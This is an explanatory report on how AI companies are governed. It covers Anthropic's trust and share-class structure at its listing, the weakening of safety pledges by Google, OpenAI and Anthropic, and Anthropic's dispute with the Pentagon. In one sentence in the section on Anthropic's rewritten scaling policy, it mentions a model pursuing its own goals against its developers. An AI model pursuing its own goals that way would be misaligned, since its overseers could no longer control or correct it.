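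The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to list, he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors on most matters. Only the trustees could fill the seat, so investors can't be blamed for the vacancy.

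The trustees have also changed. Christiano left in 2024 to work for the American government, and by the time of the listing the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of AI safety expertise is a serious weakness if the trustees have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. It matters less if their main job is to notice when a chief executive is misleading the board. Bernanke probably has more experience of standing up to powerful people than most AI researchers.

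Narasimhan and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products are safe before it can sell them.

### Who votes on what

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve a new structure that would give the founders control of most votes. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that it was modelled on Palantir, a data company whose founders have a similar arrangement. The shareholders evidently agreed, and Anthropic listed with five classes of shares:

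| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
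| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | Almost nothing | Yes |

General matters include the election of the other three directors. The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Investors bought $81.3bn of Class A stock at $83 a share in the listing, but they couldn't outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

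Investors also lost their own seat on the board. Before the listing, holders of one class of investors' shares elected a director, Yasmin Razavi. Now Class A and Class F shareholders vote together to elect the three directors whom the trustees don't choose, so the founders can choose those three.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four founders who agree can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. Amodei can't do so alone, which makes his position less secure than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta.

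The trust's power to choose most of the board resembles an older arrangement at The New York Times, which Lichtenberg (2026) names as another model in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The family that controls the newspaper elects about 70% of its directors through a separate class of shares, partly to protect the paper's editorial independence. But the family owns shares that pay dividends, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake.

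The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from some requirements that protect ordinary shareholders. For example, it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The trustees still choose their own four directors, but it is odd that an exemption Anthropic gets from having an independent trust gives a founder more influence.

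### When the founders' control ends

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times. The Class F share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times says the transition would take about three years.

The founders' power could therefore become more concentrated before it ends. If four of the seven left, the remaining three would still control the Class F share, and any two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. The mention of successors suggests the arrangement could outlast the original seven. How much this matters depends on who chooses the successors, which is not clear from the published accounts.

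After the Class F share expires, the founders will have only the votes attached to their ordinary shares, and Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. With seven directors, two or three seats would come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. This delay would matter most if the trust had also lost its share by then, because otherwise the trustees would still choose the majority.

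Anthropic has also planned for that possibility, and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the Class T share ended up with someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. But those rules only require directors to balance competing interests, so the mission would be much less protected than it is with trustees who can replace the board.

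### Who can overrule the trust now?

It is unclear what happened to the investor failsafe when Anthropic listed. Fried and Reiter still treated it as part of the company's structure in May 2026. The 2023 design also let the trustees agree changes with either the board or the other shareholders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement from several parties, but doesn't list them.

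The new share classes probably changed who could use the failsafe, even if its wording stayed the same. If it counts all general votes, investors can't reach any supermajority without the founders, because everyone outside Founder LLC has only 49.9% of the votes combined. The founders could use this safeguard, which was meant for investors, but they would need about half of the remaining votes to reach 75% and four-fifths to reach 90%.

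If the failsafe counts only Class A votes, outside investors might still be able to use it. Amazon and Google, which also profit from selling Anthropic computing power, couldn't vote their Class N shares. But excluding these two large investors would also make every remaining vote count for more.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Class E shares make this plausible. The founders can already win any general vote alone, so Anthropic had little reason to give employees special votes unless the founders couldn't decide some matters by themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express both confirm that employees can vote on limited matters, but neither says which ones. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore reasonable but still needs checking against the exact terms.

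If he is right, it matters which employees get the votes. He says the number of Class E shares an employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged 100,000 shares gets about 100 times as many votes as someone who has pledged 1,000. This gives the most influence to the employees who have pledged the most, and they may care more about the mission than an ordinary investor does. But they also chose to work for the founders, and many would probably trust the founders over five trustees they had never met.

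Class E shares expire along with the Class F share, so any power the founders and employees have to overrule the trust together should end once most of the founders have gone. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would be strongest after the founders stop leading the company, when a mission most needs protection from new managers. But Anthropic may build its most dangerous models while the founders are still in charge and the trust is weaker.

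### If the trustees turned against the founders

Suppose the founders are three weeks from releasing a model that the trustees believe could help people make biological weapons, and the trustees conclude that the founders have abandoned the mission.

Before the trustees can act, they have to find out what the company is planning. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to tell them in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model or if most of its shares were about to change hands. An ordinary product release might not count as a transfer, so the trustees may have to learn of one from directors, employees or the press. Even formal notice can leave them little time, as an earlier version of the charter gave them only five days' notice before a sale of half the voting power.

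They then need all four of their board seats filled. If one is empty, as it was for much of 2026, they have three votes against the founders' three. They can fill the seat themselves, but they need a candidate who understands the danger and is willing to oppose a popular chief executive at short notice.

With four directors in place, the trustees can explain their concerns to them and ask them to postpone the model's release, but can't order them to. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on a release. But Delaware law gives a company's board authority over its business, so the four directors could still vote to stop the release.

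If the directors side with the founders, the trustees can replace them. The new directors would have to study the evidence before they voted, since a court would be less likely to protect an uninformed decision. These steps could easily use up the three weeks. At OpenAI, by contrast, the non-profit's safety committee can halt a release without replacing anyone.

The new majority could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, which the trustees can't do directly. The founders' votes would still keep him on the board, and he might keep his vote in Founder LLC as well. Its members lose their place if Anthropic removes them for cause, but disagreeing with the trustees about a model's safety may not count as cause. The board could in theory end the founders' control by making five of them leave, but they would keep the Class F share for about three more years, and it would be hard to run Anthropic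 in the meantime.

The founders have several ways to resist:

| What the founders could do | What might stop them |
|---|---|
| Use the failsafe to remove the trustees or their powers | They would probably need employees' or other shareholders' votes, and the threshold isn't public |
| Go to court, arguing that the trustees had ignored shareholders' interests | The trust's purpose lets trustees weigh the public's interests too |
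| Refuse to approve changes that need a shareholder vote, such as a merger | The board could still stop the model without such a vote |
| Resign and take employees with them | They would need money, computing power and employees willing to leave |

The strongest threat is probably a staff walkout, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic's founders are in some respects better placed to lead one than Altman was. All seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and they include the people who run the company's research and computing. However, Altman's supporters could have moved straight to Microsoft. Anthropic's staff would need a similar offer, and many would forfeit unvested shares, though a new employer could compensate them.

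The trustees wouldn't lose money if the company collapsed, and they don't work with the founders every day, so they are harder to pressure than directors who own shares. But because of that distance, they may know less about the model than almost anyone else in a dispute, and employees may side with people they know. The trustees' best chance would be to act early through directors whom both the founders and staff respected, because the company would already be in a crisis by the time they had to replace the directors.

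A court might also have to decide which of two groups was Anthropic's rightful board if the founders claimed to have removed the trustees on the same day that the trustees replaced the directors. Hiltzik says nobody knows what would happen if the trustees' majority tried to correct the founders' course, and calls this one of the murkier aspects of the structure.

### Giving the money away

The seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic shares to charity. According to Financial Express, they together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, including some options and other rights to shares. At $83 a share, these holdings would be worth about $141bn and the pledge about $113bn, before the cost of exercising any options. The founders would keep about $28bn, or $4bn each on average.

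The pledge reduces the founders' financial reason to rush a model out. If a release raised the share price by 10%, an average founder's shares would gain about $2bn, but the founder would keep only $400m of it. That is still a lot of money, although it may not mean much to someone who already has $4bn. The founders may care more about winning the race or seeing their work succeed, and the pledge doesn't change those motives.

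The founders' pledge could also conflict with their control of the company, because a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. If a gift to charity counted as a sale, a founder who gave away 80% quickly might lose their vote. That would give them a reason to delay the donation for as long as they wanted to stay in control.

Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. At the company's market value at the end of November, 5% would be worth about $65bn, making the fund one of the world's largest charitable funds. The fund can't vote its shares because they are Class N. They generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer buys them.

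The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and also chooses its directors. An organization with both roles might hesitate to block a profitable model if it wanted more money for hospitals. Anthropic separates the roles, so its trustees don't have that conflict. But neither the fund nor the founders' pledge makes Anthropic's models safer, and both are worth more when Anthropic makes more money.

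### Protection from whom?

The structure protects Anthropic from an unwanted takeover. In the Boston 25 News article, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Elon Musk even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company, because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought it was worth. A bidder who offered double the market price for Anthropic would need the support of both its founders and a board whose majority the trust chooses, and either group could refuse.

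Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that this structure could make it harder to complete an unwelcome merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. The company also warned that the founders' and trustees' interests might differ from those of other shareholders.

The founders need this protection only if they remain willing to give up profit for safety, but it protects them equally if they don't. Hiltzik, who describes the founders' control as designed to be "impregnable", objects mainly that ordinary shareholders can do nothing if Anthropic's managers turn out not to be up to the challenge. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about customers, whose access to Claude depends on the judgement of a few people they can't influence.

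The trust can replace four of Anthropic's seven directors, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. Meta's outside shareholders can do less. So Hiltzik goes too far if he means that nobody can challenge the founders. But he is right that the founders don't answer to the public, and the trustees answer to hardly anyone either. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence.

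Giving investors more power wouldn't necessarily protect Anthropic's mission. The shareholders who bought $81.3bn of stock would be more likely to complain about an expensive delay than about a dangerous release. Public shareholders who could remove incompetent founders could also remove careful ones. The public might be safer with trustees who had a clear right to stop a model themselves.

Anthropic could at least make it easier to judge how secure the trustees are. Before the listing, loops called on it to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models. Investors and trustees presumably need to know how large a majority can overrule the trust. Making that figure public would burden Anthropic far less than delaying a model.

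## Which pledges did AI companies drop or weaken?

AI companies can rewrite most of their safety promises without outside approval. Trustees and non-profit directors can defend only the promises a company still makes. Google deleted a promise about weapons, and Anthropic rewrote a promise to pause. OpenAI reportedly never gave one of its safety teams the computing power it had promised.

### Google's weapons pledge

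In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and that some resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract. *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News) reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles a few days later, in June.

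Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people. It also ruled out AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and for any technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google called these principles "concrete standards" and linked them to its founders' 2004 letter, in which they accepted short-term trade-offs for long-term gains.

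Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had campaigned against Google's military work, called the pledge's weapons promise "really strong" but thought its surveillance promise left too much leeway. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In their place, it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). Almost any project could meet that description. The campaign group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

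Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018 and described a "global competition" for AI leadership, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025). They also argued that democracies should lead in AI. They didn't mention the promises Google had just removed, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

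The pledge cost Google little money for a company of its size. In October 2018 it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. The Pentagon contract it won in July 2025 was worth at most $200m, or about 0.05% of its parent company's revenue that year. Keeping the pledge might have hurt Google more by reducing its goodwill with the government, which was also suing it over its market power. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* adds that the pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, so dropping it brought Google into line with its main rivals for government work.

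### DeepMind's ethics board

Google had earlier agreed to create an ethics board for DeepMind, the London AI company it bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted the board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never disclosed its members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and a few months later Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival.

The founders then spent years trying to make DeepMind more independent. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they had asked for the kind of legal structure that non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google, which would have been paying for a laboratory it no longer fully controlled, ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power, because it had lost £477m in 2019 and its parent company had written off £1.1bn of its debts.

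In 2014, DeepMind's leaders also got Google to agree not to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to a 2024 report in Time. Nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. Nine months later, Hassabis, a founder who had helped negotiate the 2014 agreement, signed the blog post that accompanied the end of the weapons pledge.

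In March 2019, Google also announced an eight-member external council to advise on its 2018 principles, but dissolved it nine days later after employees objected to one of the members. The council could only have given advice, and by 2025 Google did not have to consult any outside body.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 25 other members when it closed.

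*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount in its ordinary quarterly budget. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing, though one source said the problem had existed from the start.

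Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into wider research (Goldman, 2024). Altman and Greg Brockman responded that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work, and they put more weight on testing the models it was already building. They didn't say whether the company had delivered the 20%, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions either.

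Nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure approximates what OpenAI had secured, the team would have received at most 0.04 gigawatts for four years, equal to about 7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. At 5% a year, OpenAI could have met the whole four-year promise with about eight days of its 2025 capacity.

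The promise was therefore hardest to keep at the beginning, when chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them for ChatGPT's customers, and it became easier every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7bn on computing in 2024, and 7% of that is a little under $500m. A team of 25 might have struggled to use that much computing well. But managers refused its requests for chips, so it didn't already have more than it could use.

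When American senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". This wording would let OpenAI count many kinds of safety work, including work it would have done anyway to prepare its products for release. The original four years run until July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI can still keep the promise, although computing provided in 2027 would come too late for the experiments the team wanted to run in 2024.

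Anthropic gave a figure of its own in September 2026. In one sample week that July, safety work took up roughly 6% of its AI research computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This looks much worse than 20%, but the two figures measure different things:

| | OpenAI's 20% | Anthropic's 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | A promise | A measurement |
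| Share of what? | All the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | The computing Anthropic used for AI research |
| For what? | One research programme | Safety work in general |
| Over what period? | Four years | One week |

If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research and the rest to customers, 6% of research computing is 3% of the total. OpenAI's pledge, on its most generous reading, would have come to about 2% of its capacity in 2025. We can't tell from these figures which company takes safety more seriously, and one week in July may not be typical. Hindustan Times also notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't include how much money it spends on safety, which would be easier to compare from year to year.

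### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic (2023) required tests for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were designed to give a warning well before the model became dangerous. If a model failed one and the next level of safeguards wasn't ready, training had to stop while staff checked whether the warning was real. If it was, training could resume only once the safeguards were in place.

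In 2023, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that if another company's model poses a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

Anthropic weakened some of these commitments before it rewrote the policy. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this an "escape clause". In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for level 4 before it built level 3 models. On 14 May 2025, it expanded the kinds of insider that its level 3 security did not have to stop from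 stealing a model. Eight days later, it first used level 3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model had little effect on the risk. That may be true, but Anthropic should expect the timing to raise suspicion.

In the complete rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic made any duty to pause depend on its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations, and the last row of this table covers what they leave out:

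| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
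| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No duty to delay |

In February, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. A model could help people make biological weapons long before it met this demanding standard, and Anthropic would then have to keep its level 3 protections but would have no written duty to pause. The last row also describes today's close race. Anthropic's duty to delay disappears as its lead shrinks, so its policy in effect adopts the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

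Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high. The company also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the best-equipped states as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

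Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the old policy and used the escape clause instead, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. They welcomed Anthropic's new promise to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has met them. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

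Critics objected most to how Anthropic had described the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic replied to the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to account. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped trusting any company's safety promises.

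Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, as Karnofsky says, but readers in 2023 had reason to expect the pledge to last. Anthropic had used the words "we commit to pause" and said it expected most updates to be small. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no veto. The trust's appointees didn't gain their brief majority on the board until two months after the rewrite.

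Critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its latest model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The rewrite removed the threshold and the obligation. In the company's defence, it had already volunteered to write similar reports for its newest models, and published one on 10 February. It also says that the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen".

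Keeping the old wording in February 2026 would therefore have cost Anthropic nothing at first, but acting on it later could have been very expensive. Anthropic's sales were running at about $14bn a year that February. If a pause had frozen them there, its third-quarter revenue would have been $3.5bn instead of $16.96bn. This is an extreme case, because existing models would probably have kept winning customers. But Anthropic was partly responsible for the size of the potential loss. It had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, yet by the end of September 2026 it had signed $895.4bn of purchase and lease commitments. The 2026 policy doesn't include the financial promise among its governance commitments.

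Anthropic has since strengthened parts of the policy. In April it gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In the July 2026 version, it still writes that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its recommendations for the whole industry.

### "As long as is necessary"

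Amodei sounded much firmer when Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times quotes his message that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

Taken literally, this promise is stronger than the February policy, because it doesn't depend on the company having a lead or on what rivals do. But Amodei didn't explain how much confidence the company needs, who has to have it, or what evidence would be enough. The 2023 policy was much more specific, with tests, intervals between them, and instructions for what to do when a model failed.

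Amodei's statement also doesn't change the policy, which only the board can amend. The policy leaves the company free to pause, so he can announce that it intends to without contradicting the policy. If he later decided that a careless rival made waiting too dangerous, he could argue that he had still followed the written policy. The statement is therefore better understood as saying how he intends to use his discretion than as a new commitment. He announced the six-week training delay eleven days later, which suggests that he meant it at the time.

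Hardly anyone could enforce the statement. Customers and the public have no contract based on it. Shareholders might sue if they could show that Amodei didn't believe it when he made it, but a court might well find such broad language too vague for investors to rely on. Shareholders would also have little reason to sue over a release that made them money, at least until something went wrong. The trustees are in the best position to enforce it because they can replace most of the directors, but they would have to decide for themselves what "as long as is necessary" means.

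### Scoring companies on their promises

Well-known cases can mislead, because journalists write more about broken promises than about kept ones. Two projects have tried to judge companies more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting models from theft and helping people recognise AI-made content. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them.

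OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting the files that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study therefore measures openness as well as compliance. It also covers only the promises made to the White House, which did not include OpenAI's computing pledge. OpenAI could therefore come first even though it had reportedly failed to keep that pledge, one of its best known. Even so, the low scores show that outsiders often can't check whether a company is keeping its promises.

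The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

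The experts make more judgements than Wang and colleagues did, and a different panel might give different grades. The institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so companies may suspect that it chose demanding standards. It also grades what companies do now rather than whether they kept their promises. A company that never promised to pause loses no marks for failing to pause, and one that replaces an ambitious promise with better reporting could score higher in one area and lower in another. The December edition came too early to cover Anthropic's rewrite.

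### Bad faith or honest revision?

A company may change a promise in good faith because it has learned something that would have led it to make a different promise in the first place. One way to tell is to check which of its reasons for the change rely on new information and which it already knew about when it made the promise.

Some new information does support Anthropic's change. It couldn't have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biological tests would be, and it had reason to hope governments would do more. But it had already considered competition in 2023 and decided that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Anthropic did have more to lose to rivals as it grew. We would expect a time-inconsistent promise to fail this way, since the company had already benefited from the trust the promise earned.

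Google replaced its promise not to build weapons without mentioning the old one. That promise was clear, so Google could have explained why it no longer agreed with it. It can fairly say that AI became more useful to armed forces after 2018, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many people's views on working with them. OpenAI offered no new information to justify changing its computing pledge. It didn't announce the change, and safety researchers had to learn how little the pledge meant in practice by having their requests refused.

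This makes OpenAI's conduct the hardest of the three to defend and Anthropic's the easiest, at least on openness. Anthropic publishes its old policies beside the new ones, and in 2024 it reported its own lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. None of this shows what the executives privately intended. OpenAI's executives may have sincerely planned in July 2023 to provide the chips, then decided by October that other uses mattered more. In that case they didn't lie, but they still failed to keep the commitment.

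A precise promise is useful even if nobody can enforce it, because it is harder to drop unnoticed. OpenAI promised a percentage without saying how it would be calculated, so it could fall short without admitting it. Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's pause pledge were clearer, so each company had to rewrite its text in public, where critics could compare the versions.

Conditions that a company adds later deserve more suspicion than ones it includes from the start. A promise to pause only if rivals do the same can be sensible, and people who hear it know about the condition. Anthropic added its first broad exception based on rivals' actions in a footnote a year after it made the promise, while its employees continued to describe the policy as binding. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous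 model without comparable safeguards.

Nobody outside the companies could object before a change took effect, either. Anthropic's trustees had to be consulted, but Google had dissolved its advisory council, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had lost its only powerful supporter. Even a short delay would have let employees, customers and officials question the reasons while the old promise still applied. OpenAI must now give California 21 days' notice before some changes to its structure. Anthropic has promised only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it published the February 2026 rewrite on the day it took effect.

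## When did an AI company pay a price to keep its word?

AI companies have sometimes refused contracts, stopped training or held back models, and each time they could present the loss as proof of good faith. To judge such cases, it helps to ask whether the company lost something we can measure, whether it kept its word once it knew how much it would lose, and whether a company acting only in its own interest would have done the same.

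Whether a self-interested company would have done the same thing often matters most. Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be committed to the public or purely self-interested, and that a committed company would hold back a certain model 90% of the time. If a self-interested company would hold it back 60% of the time, seeing the company do so raises the chance that it is committed from 50% to only 60%. If a self-interested company would hold it back 10% of the time, the chance rises to 90%.

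### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account of what followed. In September 2025, the department insisted on having Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

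The dispute became public in February 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the department suggested it could make the company drop the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei still refused. He said current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he didn't rule out such weapons in the future.

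President Trump then ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label associated with suppliers that a hostile country might use for spying or sabotage. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

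The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, and struck down one of the designations. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates her ruling to 27 August. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

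On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented; she didn't think an honest and open restriction was the kind of risk the law covers.

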